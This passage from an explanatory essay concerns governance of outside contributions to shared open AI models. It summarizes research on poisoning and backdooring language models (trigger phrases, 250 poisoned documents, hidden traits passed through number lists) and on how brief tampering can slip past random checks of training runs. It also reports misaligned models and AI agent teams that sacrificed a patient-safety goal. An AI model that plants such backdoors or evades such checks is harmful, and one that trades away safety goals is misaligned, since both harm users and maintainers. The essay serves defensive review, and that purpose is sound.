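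Stopping training earlier can also help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. A maintainer who likes an update but not its side effects could ask the contributor for an earlier copy.

### Overfitting, unreliable graders and cost

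Public tests become less informative as people use them. A contributor may train on the questions, or submit the highest-scoring of many attempts. Suppose a contributor makes 100 versions of a model, each of which would answer 90% of all possible questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, the best version would typically score above 92% on a test of 1,000 questions by luck alone, and the contributor could honestly report an improvement that doesn't exist.

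The model may also have seen the questions before the contributor changed it. Domingues and colleagues can't rule this out for the open models they tested, and they suggest rewording the questions to check whether a model has memorized them. Private tests help, but each detailed score gives contributors some information about the questions. Maintainers can limit this by reporting only pass or fail and replacing the questions regularly. But contributors can't challenge a faulty question they never see, so a project might publish its private questions when it retires them. Neither public nor private tests are likely to include the secret trigger of a backdoor.

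Scoring a filter is simple because it either blocks a prompt or doesn't. A chat model's answers each need to be judged, and many projects use another AI model for this. In the ten-language test, Vij and colleagues found that the AI grader's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

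*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on answers to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. One grader's scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.48, and 0.48 is worse than guessing. Running the same grader twice doesn't expose such errors. The grader that Schreiber and Goldstein used gave identical scores 94% of the time when run twice, but it agreed only moderately with a different grader.

People also update the AI models they use as graders. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied AI graders that judge search results and found a 6.7% regression when the underlying model changed from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Maintainers should pin the grader to one version and use it to score both the old and new models. Otherwise, they may mistake a change in the grader for a change in the model.

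Even a fairly good grader can add more false flips than the update causes real ones. Suppose two versions give equally acceptable answers to 2,000 prompts, and a grader makes independent mistakes on 5% of answers. It will score the two versions differently on about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 2,000 = 190 prompts, and about half of these will look like negative flips. The grader is still useful for choosing what people read, because they can read 190 pairs of answers much faster than 2,000. They should also read a sample of the pairs it scored the same, because it may have accepted two harmful answers that both began with a warning.

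All this takes a lot of computing and human work. Domingues and colleagues generated ten answers to each open-ended prompt, possibly as many as about 32,000 for each model, and had two AI graders score them. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once because repeating the training would have cost too much. The ten-language test required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and reviewers who knew each language, and most languages still had only a few reviewers.

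A project with little money could run a small fixed set of tests on every pull request and run the full gate only before each release. The full gate would then test the merged changes together, which OpenAI's case shows is necessary. If a release with eight changes fails because of one bad change, the maintainers can find it in three rounds by retesting with half of the remaining suspects removed each time. If several changes cause the harm together, as OpenAI believes happened in its case, the maintainers may have to test many more combinations.

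## Fourth view: accept data and recipes, and rebuild the model

Tests find only the problems somebody thought to test for, so the most cautious reviewers want to control what goes into a model. Under their approach, a project would refuse finished weights from outsiders. Contributors would instead submit things people can read, such as training examples, training code or filter rules. Maintainers would review these and train the official version on a machine they control.

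Under this rule, the person offering the Portuguese update might send 2,000 Portuguese conversations and a training script. If each conversation has about 200 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), one Portuguese speaker could read them all in about 20 hours. Another maintainer would check that the script doesn't load extra data or weights. Maintainers could argue about one bad conversation the way programmers argue about one line of code. The project's machine, disconnected from the internet, would then fine-tune the official model on exactly those conversations.

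Software projects have a similar practice called reproducible builds. Several people independently compile the same public source code, and if they all get an identical file, they know that the official file came from that source. This addresses xz's mismatched release archive, but not the unreadable test files that Jia Tan put in the repository itself. Similarly, rebuilding a model doesn't reveal harmful data in a training set that is too large to read.

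### What a rebuild needs

To repeat a training run, people need the data in the order the model saw it, the code and its library versions, every setting, and the starting weights. They also need the random seeds, the numbers that start the random number generators used for tasks such as shuffling data. To start partway through, they need intermediate checkpoints that include the running averages the training program keeps for each weight, because the next training step depends on them.

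Few publishers release all this. *OLMo* (2024) describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that came with its full training corpus, code, logs, tools for reconstructing the order of the data, and more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extends this to every later stage of training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents another fully open family of models, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing center CSCS.

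A project that fine-tunes Qwen can rebuild its own additions, but it has to accept Alibaba's original weights without being able to rebuild them. A strict version of the rule would therefore allow only fully open base models. At the size of Olmo 3, this may not lower quality much. Ettinger and colleagues report that their best model, with 32 billion weights, scored 86.4 on the knowledge test MMLU and 96.2 on a math test, compared with 88.8 and 95.4 for the similarly sized Qwen 3.

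### Why two honest runs can differ

Even with all of these materials, two honest people may end up with different weights, because computers round the result of nearly every calculation. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010

Real computers keep more digits, but training involves a huge number of sums. Chips split long sums into parts and add the parts in different orders. The same seed can also give different random numbers on different chips, and changing the number of chips can change the order of the data. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences can grow.

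*DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly make training repeatable on identical machines, and that this can reduce the speed of the backward pass of attention by up to 37.9%. This part of training helps work out how to adjust the weights that relate each token to the others. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. But someone with a different kind of chip may still get different numbers, which makes outside checking difficult.

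The company Gensyn built a model that avoids this problem. Its developers fixed the order of every sum, made random numbers depend only on the seed and a position, and kept the data in the same order regardless of the number of machines (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Anyone can replay any single training step on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. The release includes a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

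This made training about five times slower than with well-optimized ordinary software. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, and it does worse on standard tests. Donaghy and colleagues also call their library for reproducible arithmetic proprietary, which is awkward in a project meant to reduce the need for trust.

### Checking part of a training run

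Maintainers who train the official version themselves don't need to match anyone else's numbers, although their users may want proof of what they did. If an update is expensive to train, the maintainers might let the contributor train it and then check the work.

*SciCheck* (2026) divides training into short segments. For each one, the trainer records the state at the start, which data the segment used, and the weights at the end. The trainer has to commit to these records by publishing a hash of them. A verifier then picks some segments at random, replays them and calculates:

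error = distance between replayed and recorded end weights / distance the weights moved during the segment

If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the replay ended 0.01 away from the recorded result, the error is 0.1%. Maintainers could choose a tolerance by replaying honest segments on several kinds of hardware and measuring the errors. The tolerance should be high enough to accept honest work without leaving room for a cheat to hide a small change.

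Another option is to remove the differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a scheme in which the trainer calculates with extra precision and stores its rounding decisions so that an outside auditor can reproduce them. This slows training and takes a lot of storage, and everyone has to trust the auditor.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer's software log a small fingerprint of the weights at every step and replay occasional steps. Training a model with 2 billion weights this way took at most 1.19 times as long. The log can also show whether the trainer used a particular document. But the practical version runs a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own machine and assumes the trainer can't tamper with it, though a determined attacker might.

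Random checks are good at exposing a run that is fake throughout, but they can easily miss a brief intervention. If a cheat alters a share f of the steps and a verifier checks k steps at random, the chance of missing every altered step is about (1 − f)^k. Open-1B's training took roughly 85,000 steps. If someone had added one extra document to each of 250 steps, 100 checks would miss all of those steps about 75% of the time, and 1,000 checks would miss them about 5% of the time. These figures assume exact replay. If the replay only has to match within a tolerance, a verifier might not notice one extra document among the 4.7 million tokens in a step. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run, which would work if enough people took part.

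### How little poisoned data it takes

A successful rebuild proves that a model came from particular data, but the data itself may be harmful. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

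The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens for the largest model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data.

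Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is the more likely route for an outside contribution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A maintainer therefore can't count on a large, clean dataset to dilute a small bad contribution.

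The backdoor in the study made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behavior, and more complex ones might need more data. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

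Later work suggests that backdoors can survive those stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the early training data of small models, then trained the models as agents on clean data. Some of the agents still took a harmful action when they met the trigger, although they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The researchers conclude that an agent's security depends partly on where its training data came from.

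An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated inserting comments into web pages and then processed the pages with filters like those used for Olmo 3's data. They estimate that an attempt on a random page would succeed about 0.13% of the time. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, and the filters removed most of those pages. But web collections are so large that 0.13% of their pages would outnumber the Wikipedia articles in Olmo 3's data.

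Hu and colleagues found that backdoors worked better in larger models, but Graf and colleagues, who tried to bias models toward particular companies, found that instruction training removed more of the bias in larger ones. The two studies had such different goals that neither result gives maintainers a general rule about model size.

No one can read a web-scale dataset. Olmo 3's main training set has 5.9 trillion tokens, which would take one person about 34,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewing data at that scale means that people check samples and programs filter the data.

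### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Reading every example may not be enough either. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
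2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It generally didn't occur when the teacher and student came from different base models. A reviewer who read all the training data would have seen only numbers.

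Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. When they removed the system prompt used in training, the rate fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on the adapter's inner width and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that number lists can also carry a backdoor. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on about 90,000 of its number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% on female names, well below the teachers' 95.5%.

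Those students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next token, which carry more information than text. A student trained only on the text needed 4.5 million number lists and never exceeded 17.0%. All the students used adapters, so the study doesn't contradict Nief and colleagues' finding about training all the weights. In a separate test, Dubiński and colleagues found that a letter-counting skill did not pass to a student built on a different base model.

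These results suggest some precautions. Maintainers can require contributors to name the model that generated any synthetic data, and refuse data from unapproved versions of the project's own base model. They can accept only text, without the probabilities. They could also train all the weights, although nobody has shown that this stops every kind of hidden transfer. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that automated data checks caught standard poisons but missed a subtler kind that could pass between unrelated models, though it did not test human reviewers.

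### Why inspected data still helps

Supporters of rebuilding can accept all these findings and still prefer data to weights. An outsider who can submit weights can edit a single fact directly, as Mithril did with PoisonGPT. Submitting only data gives the outsider less control over the result and leaves the data with the maintainers. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers must choose their poisoned data first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the model.

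Suppose users discover that a phrase makes the Portuguese model misbehave. If the maintainers have the training data, they can search it for the phrase, see who submitted the examples and look at that person's other contributions. A search may not reveal a trait hidden in number lists, but they could still retrain without one contributor's data and see whether the problem goes away. If they had accepted only weights, they could return to the previous version, but they would learn much less about what went wrong.

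Retraining can also remove a bad contribution while keeping the good ones that came later. How much retraining this takes depends on when the bad data entered. If it entered during fine-tuning, the maintainers can start again from the base model. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through the main training run, at least one would probably appear in the first 1% of the run, so almost every checkpoint would be suspect. Projects would therefore be wise to add outside contributions as late in training as they can.

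The maintainers would still have to test the rebuilt model's behavior, since a reviewer may not recognize subtly wrong advice in the data.

### What rebuilding costs

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 32-billion-weight reasoning model at $2.75 million. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, at $2 per chip per hour. About 47 of those days went to building the base model and nine to later training, which included repeated runs to find good settings. The table uses the same hourly chip price for other work. The filter is a hypothetical model with 1.6 billion weights, fine-tuned on 100,000 messages of 200 tokens each, with three passes through the data. Its cost is calculated from training speeds that Donaghy and colleagues measured.

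| What the project trains | Computing | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small filter, with ordinary software | Half a chip-hour | $1 |
| Small filter, with exact reproducibility | 3 chip-hours | $6 |
| One supervised fine-tuning run of Olmo 3 32B | 256 chips for 36 hours | $18,000 |
| Open-1B, from scratch | 48 chips for 29.5 days | $68,000 |
| Extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 32B | 224 chips for 21 days | $226,000 |
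| Olmo 3 32B, from scratch through reasoning training | Up to 1,024 chips for 56 days | $2.75 million |

Almost any project could afford to rebuild a filter for every pull request, and a word list needs no training. Reading the data would cost far more than computing, since one person would need about 1,000 hours to read 100,000 messages. Most of that reading would be needed only once, because later contributors would usually add or change only a small part of the data. The maintainers would still have to trust the publisher of the filter's base model unless that model was fully open.

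A university or a well-funded nonprofit could collect approved data and fine-tune a larger model for each release, but probably not for each contribution. Only a few companies and publicly funded institutes could rebuild a large model from scratch, and they would have little reason to do so for one outsider's data. For most other projects that maintain large models, refusing all outside weights would mean giving up improvements they can't afford to reproduce.

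## Who should decide, and who can do the work?

Even with good tests and a reproducible build, somebody has to decide whether a change in behavior is wanted. Suppose a shared safety filter blocks most questions about drugs, and a contributor proposes allowing medical ones. The change would help nurses, but also some people who pose as nurses.

The maintainers test the proposal on 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 requests for help with drug misuse. The new version lets through 280 medical questions that the old one blocked, but also 30 more harmful requests. Pharmacists can check that the test questions are realistic, and a statistician can check that the sample is large enough. If the two kinds of message are equally common, the change does more good than harm only if letting through one harmful request is less than about 9.3 times (280/30) as bad as blocking one medical question. No test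 can measure how much worse one mistake is than the other. A hospital might say 3 times and a school 50 times, and both could be right about their own users.

A bug is easier to settle than the drug proposal. If the filter blocks "heroine" because it confuses the word with "heroin", everyone wants it fixed, and the maintainers only need someone who knows how. People who disagree about the drug proposal want different things, so they need a rule about who decides. The decision could belong to the project's founder, a small group, a company or the people the filter affects.

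### How Linux, Apache and Debian would decide

Only Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, can merge changes into the official version of its kernel, the core of the operating system. But he personally chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in one version, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. The rest came through subsystem maintainers, who each look after one area, such as networking or memory management. They collect the changes they have approved and ask Torvalds to merge them during a two-week window at the start of each development cycle. Some also take changes from other maintainers, though the chain rarely has more than two or three links. Each person in the chain generally trusts the one below not to send bad changes.

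A filter project organized this way might have a maintainer for medical topics, who could accept the drug proposal after talking to a few pharmacists. The founder would probably merge it without a close look. The process is quick, and the person deciding knows the subject. A school that objected could only try to persuade the maintainer or the founder. It might point out that kernel developers consider regressions, changes that break a working system, especially serious and often revert them. That principle would favor the school, whose protection worked before, over the hospital, which never had a usable filter.

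Projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, give the decision to a small group. Anyone in the community can vote, but only the votes of the project's management committee are binding. According to the foundation, a code change normally needs three votes in favor and none against. A single binding vote against is a veto that nobody can override, but the voter has to justify it on technical grounds, for example by showing that the change opens a security hole or hurts performance. A release needs at least three votes in favor and more for than against, and nobody can veto it.

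If a committee member votes against the drug proposal because "children use this filter", the veto may not count, since the reason is arguably not technical. The same member could instead object on technical grounds by calling the 30 extra harmful requests a security exposure. The result might then depend on who is better at phrasing a moral objection as a technical one. A valid veto would keep the old filter even if every other member wanted the new one.

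The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* says that vetoes do not cause gridlock. In some Apache communities, voting against a change implies that the voter has an alternative and will help with it. An opponent of the drug proposal might offer a separate setting for hospitals, and that could well be better than either version.

The volunteers behind the Linux distribution Debian have a written constitution. The current version, ratified in March 2022, lets individual developers make decisions about their own work (Debian, 2022). A Technical Committee of up to eight developers settles technical disputes as a last resort, and can overrule a developer by a 3:1 majority. The developers elect a leader every year. They can also vote on nontechnical policy, overturn the leader's decisions by a simple majority, and overturn the Technical Committee's by 2:1.

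This arrangement suits the drug proposal better, because it separates technical questions from nontechnical ones. The committee could decide whether the tests were sound, and the developers could vote on whether the filter should serve hospitals or schools by default. Someone would still have to decide whether each dispute was technical. Debian's project secretary rules on disagreements about what the constitution means.

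In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on whether to accept contributions written with AI. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight proposals, from a ban to a statement that the usual standards apply whatever tool a contributor uses. Supporters of the ban cited reasons including unclear copyright, poor quality and strain on reviewers. Others thought a ban would be unenforceable or that the tools saved volunteers time.

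Voters ranked the options, and the count compared each pair. According to the official results from Debian (2026), the winner was "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which neither endorses nor prohibits the tools and makes contributors responsible for what they submit. Voters preferred it to the ban by 287 to 115, and to its closest rival, which attached more conditions, by 203 to 148. The ban would have changed one of Debian's founding documents, so it needed three times as many votes as "None of the above", but it lost to that option by 257 to 144. The result encourages contributors to say when they used AI but doesn't require it, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*.

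Ranked voting identified an option that most voters could accept, which a yes-or-no vote on the ban could not have done. The process took five weeks from the start of discussion, so a filter project couldn't vote on every blocked phrase. The project could vote on a general policy, such as "answer medical questions unless the user mentions self-harm", and leave individual cases to its maintainers.

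Only 425 people voted. Debian's quorum formula implies that about 1,045 were eligible, all of them Debian developers. People who only use Debian had no vote. A similar vote among a model's maintainers would exclude the nurses and teenagers whose questions a filter blocks.

Companies publish many of the most popular shared models, and they don't usually hold votes. A company can pay reviewers and act within hours, and customers know whom to blame. But employees may skip its review process, as someone at xAI did with Grok's prompt, and outsiders who dislike a decision can only complain or fork the model.

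### Letting affected groups edit the prompt

A pilot project in Montréal tried giving the public more of the decision. *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) describes the project's repository of prompts for AI systems that advise on city planning. Local groups, including organizations for disabled people, immigrants and seniors, helped write 443 prompts about streets and public spaces. Rewording and expanding these brought the total to 3,317. Each prompt comes with a record of who wrote it, which neighborhood it concerns, what value it is meant to promote and how it has changed. To change a prompt, people open an issue or a pull request, and the maintainers record who merged the change and why.

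Mushkani compared three ways of running the repository. In the open state, any logged-in user can contribute, and moderators remove only spam and unsafe material. In the curated state, maintainers also apply a public checklist and quotas so that no group or topic dominates. The veto-enabled state also lets organizations that represent affected groups flag a harmful output. The prompt that produced the output then goes into quarantine until the maintainers have reviewed it, and the prompt's author can appeal.

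In the test, a language model chose between left-leaning, right-leaning and compromise options in disputes over transport and public space. It chose the compromise 24% of the time with one person's strongly opinionated prompt and 48% to 52% of the time with prompts from the repository. Reviewers from six groups, including seniors and religious minorities, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

| How the prompt was chosen | Average satisfaction | Average time to fix a harmful output |
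|---|---|---|
| One opinionated author | 4.35 | Not tested |
| Open repository | Not reported | 30.5 hours |
| Curated repository | 4.92 | 11.8 hours |
| Veto-enabled repository | 5.48 | 5.6 hours |

These results are weaker evidence for public control than they look. The comparison prompt was deliberately opinionated, so almost any ordinary prompt might have produced more compromises. A random prompt from the open repository did about as well as one chosen under quotas, which suggests the extra rules had little effect on the model's choices. The repair times come from an invented log of 50 incidents for each state, and the study used only one model. The satisfaction scores are more encouraging, especially because curation also roughly halved the inequality between the groups' average ratings.

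Compromise is also an odd goal for a filter, which must either block a question or let it through. A veto would be easier to transfer. A drug-prevention charity could flag a harmful answer and have the new medical exception quarantined, but a nurses' union could also flag a wrongly blocked question and ask for the old rule to be quarantined. The project would need to decide in advance which version applies while it reviews a complaint, and that choice might matter more than the veto itself.

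Public participation can still leave out some of the people affected. In the Montréal prompts, terms related to LGBTQ+ and Indigenous people appeared only 0.7% to 1.4% of the time, which Mushkani treats as a gap to fix through recruitment. Mushkani also warns that the loudest groups could take over, and suggests rotating maintainers and publishing figures on who participates. Another proposal is a "prompt strike", in which authors temporarily withdraw their prompts to protest misuse.

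### Letting each user set the categories

A filter project could avoid some of these disputes by letting users choose the categories. The publisher usually picks them. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, largely follows a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Llama Guard's list puts medical advice under "specialized advice" and making narcotics under "non-violent crimes", so a question about drugs could fall under either. The list is part of the text the model reads, so a user can remove or reword a category without retraining. The model may follow the new wording less reliably, because it was trained with the original list.

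ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open tools for online safety, supports a more flexible design. In October 2025, OpenAI worked with it to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify messages according to a written policy instead of a fixed list of categories. Whoever runs a model writes the policy in ordinary language, so a hospital and a school could use the same weights with different policies, and neither would need the other's approval. ROOST also set up a GitHub community where people who use such models can share what works.

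This lets people address a dispute by editing a policy they can read instead of changing weights, although they still have to test how the model applies the edit. OpenAI cautions that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can do better than one that reads a policy. Small organizations may lack the time to write a policy and will probably copy an example, so whoever maintains the popular examples will in effect set the categories for many users. The maintainers of the weights also keep some control, because a new version could interpret "medical question" differently under the same policy.

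### What projects write down

Projects often start accepting changes well before they settle who decides on them. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) studied the written rules of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three widely used programming frameworks for building AI models. It traced the history of 109 documents through 1,754 recorded changes, up to the end of 2024.

Rules about everyday work, such as how to submit code and who reviews it, tended to appear within a project's first two years. Rules about what roles exist and how people get them mostly came later and changed less often. The three projects had similar rules for everyday work but different ones for roles. For example, PyTorch promotes maintainers on merit, while Paddle requires candidates to have completed high-quality pull requests and been recommended by an existing committer, someone trusted to merge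 code.

Qiu and colleagues derive 33 recommended practices from this history, but they studied software for building models, not the models themselves. The contribution rules they found cover pull request size, code quality and documentation style. The closest match for the drug proposal is the process for suggesting major features, which requires contributors to explain the purpose and likely effects before they write code. A filter project could borrow that process, but it probably shouldn't copy the usual order, because even its first pull request could cause a dispute about values.

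### More contributions than people to review them

Whoever has the right to decide also needs time to review proposals, and AI has made proposals much easier to produce. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined the AI policies of 67 prominent open-source projects as of February 2026. Maintainers' most consistent complaint about code was that AI made it easier to write but no easier to check. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a popular tool for configuring the command line, wrote that "review is the bottleneck. Not code generation." The maintainers of FastAPI, a tool for building web services, called low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". When one contributor sent Node.js a 19,000-line change written with Claude Code, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

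Yang and colleagues sorted the policies by their main approach:

| Approach | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI-written work out | 14 | QEMU declines anything it believes an AI tool wrote |
| Accept it under special conditions | 40 | llama.cpp requires disclosure and allows AI only as an assistant |
| Apply the usual standards to everything | 13 | curl has the same quality and licensing rules whether or not AI is used |

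Many projects also limit incoming work. Jaeger restricts how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. The tldraw drawing project automatically closes all pull requests from outsiders and says it will do so until GitHub provides better controls. After receiving many made-up security reports, curl stopped paying rewards for finding vulnerabilities.

These policies show that many maintainers feel overwhelmed, but they don't show how common the problem is, because Yang and colleagues chose famous projects and then followed links to others with AI policies. Their study also didn't measure whether the policies work. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found visible signs of AI help in 8.4% of 23,237 pull requests. The rate was 68.8% in one project, ClickHouse, and 7.0% across the rest. The true share is higher, since many contributors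 leave no sign that they used AI.

Reviewing changes in behavior could be an even bigger burden. A language model can write a hundred plausible filter rules in a few minutes, and each might need thousands of test messages and several human readers. Maintainers of a filter would therefore have good reason to require contributors to agree with them on the problem before submitting a solution. PyTorch already does this by asking contributors to open an issue first.

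ezyang, in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, offers advice from years of helping outside contributors get changes into PyTorch. Maintainers should stop letting notifications from strangers decide what they work on. They should give an unknown contributor one chance, and close a pull request they don't like with a brief explanation. If a change is good but needs mechanical corrections, the maintainer should take it over and have an AI agent finish it. ezyang admits that this is hard on beginners.

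ezyang thinks that a project that normally requires one maintainer's approval shouldn't require a second when a maintainer takes over an outsider's change. This would be risky for a shared model, because the second approval is one of the few remaining checks on new weights.

### A manifest for work prepared by AI agents

Contributors' own AI tools could help prepare changes for review. Gao and colleagues examined 50 repositories and found that 58% had instructions telling AI agents how to work on the code. Only 4% specified what evidence must accompany an AI-written or high-risk change, and none had a complete set of rules for reviewing such changes.

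One proposal is for each project to add a file called an Agent Governance Manifest, which both people and programs can read. It divides the project into areas of low, medium, high and critical risk, and lists the evidence required for changes to each. In the prototype, documentation is low risk and login code is critical. The contributor's agent reads the manifest, prepares the change and fills in a report on the tests it ran and anything missing. For riskier changes, a human contributor must confirm the report and take responsibility. The maintainers' own agent can then check that the report is complete, but a human maintainer makes the decision.

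In a trial, 15 people reviewed sample contributions with and without the manifest's materials. They assigned the correct risk level in 37 of 38 reviews with the materials and 15 of 37 without them. They also rated the materials 6.14 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 3.27 for ordinary materials.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the manifest defines the correct risk level. Reviewers who had it could look up the answer, while the others had to guess. The trial shows that people can find and use a project's written rules, but it doesn't show that reviewers with a manifest reject more bad changes.

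In a separate trial, 15 contributors used agents to prepare 45 reports. All 45 final reports had the right risk level and review status, and 41 passed a strict format check. But no contributor changed any evidence before confirming it. The agents may have made no mistakes worth correcting, or the contributors may have confirmed the reports without reading them closely. If the second explanation is right, human confirmation makes someone responsible for a report but does little to catch errors in it.

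For the drug proposal, a manifest could classify any change to a category as critical. It could require test results for each language and for both medical and harmful questions, and name the group that must approve the change. Maintainers would then not have to request the same evidence every time.

### Whether AI reviewers help

Maintainers who can't find enough human reviewers might add AI ones, but an experiment on teams of AI agents suggests that adding reviewers isn't enough. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on Anthropic's Claude models.

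In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be

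(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable ones.

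Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. They also repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. They got the best results by having the manager write a document of safety requirements and making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it.

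The reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Psychologists have long studied this in people. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and less likely to fix a danger they noticed outside their own part. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task. They explained less in a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a team's behavior on one task is a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

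The agents in this experiment were building software together, and nobody tested whether they could judge a stranger's pull request. Human maintainers may also behave differently. Still, the result is a warning about two-person approval, since each approver may assume the other has run the tests. A project could reduce that risk with little effort by naming one person who must check how the whole release behaves and can block it. AI agents could do the mechanical work, such as confirming that a contributor ran every required test.

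A safety lead wouldn't settle the drug proposal, though. In the sepsis task, the researchers had defined safety as catching more cases. But in a dispute over a filter, both sides can claim to be protecting people, because a nurse who can't get an answer about an overdose may lose a patient. The project would have to define safety before asking anyone to enforce it.

### What EU law requires

The law settles some questions of responsibility, but not which behavior a project should prefer. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, defines an open-source software steward as a company, foundation or other legal entity, other than the product's manufacturer, that gives lasting support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable. A foundation that supports a widely used filter could qualify, but a volunteer working alone would not, because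 an individual is not a legal entity in this sense.

Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy that covers secure development and vulnerability handling. They must cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that they are involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They are exempt from the Act's fines. Manufacturers have had to report such vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, but under the Act's timetable, the article on stewards doesn't apply until December 11, 2027.

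The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to, among other things, document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of the documentation unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

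Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another provider's model generally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. For ordinary training of the same model, computing is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original 8-billion-parameter chat model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a contributor would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to exceed that threshold. The 2,000 conversations in the Portuguese update contain about 400,000 tokens. A contributor could make a model far more dangerous with that little training and still not count as its provider.

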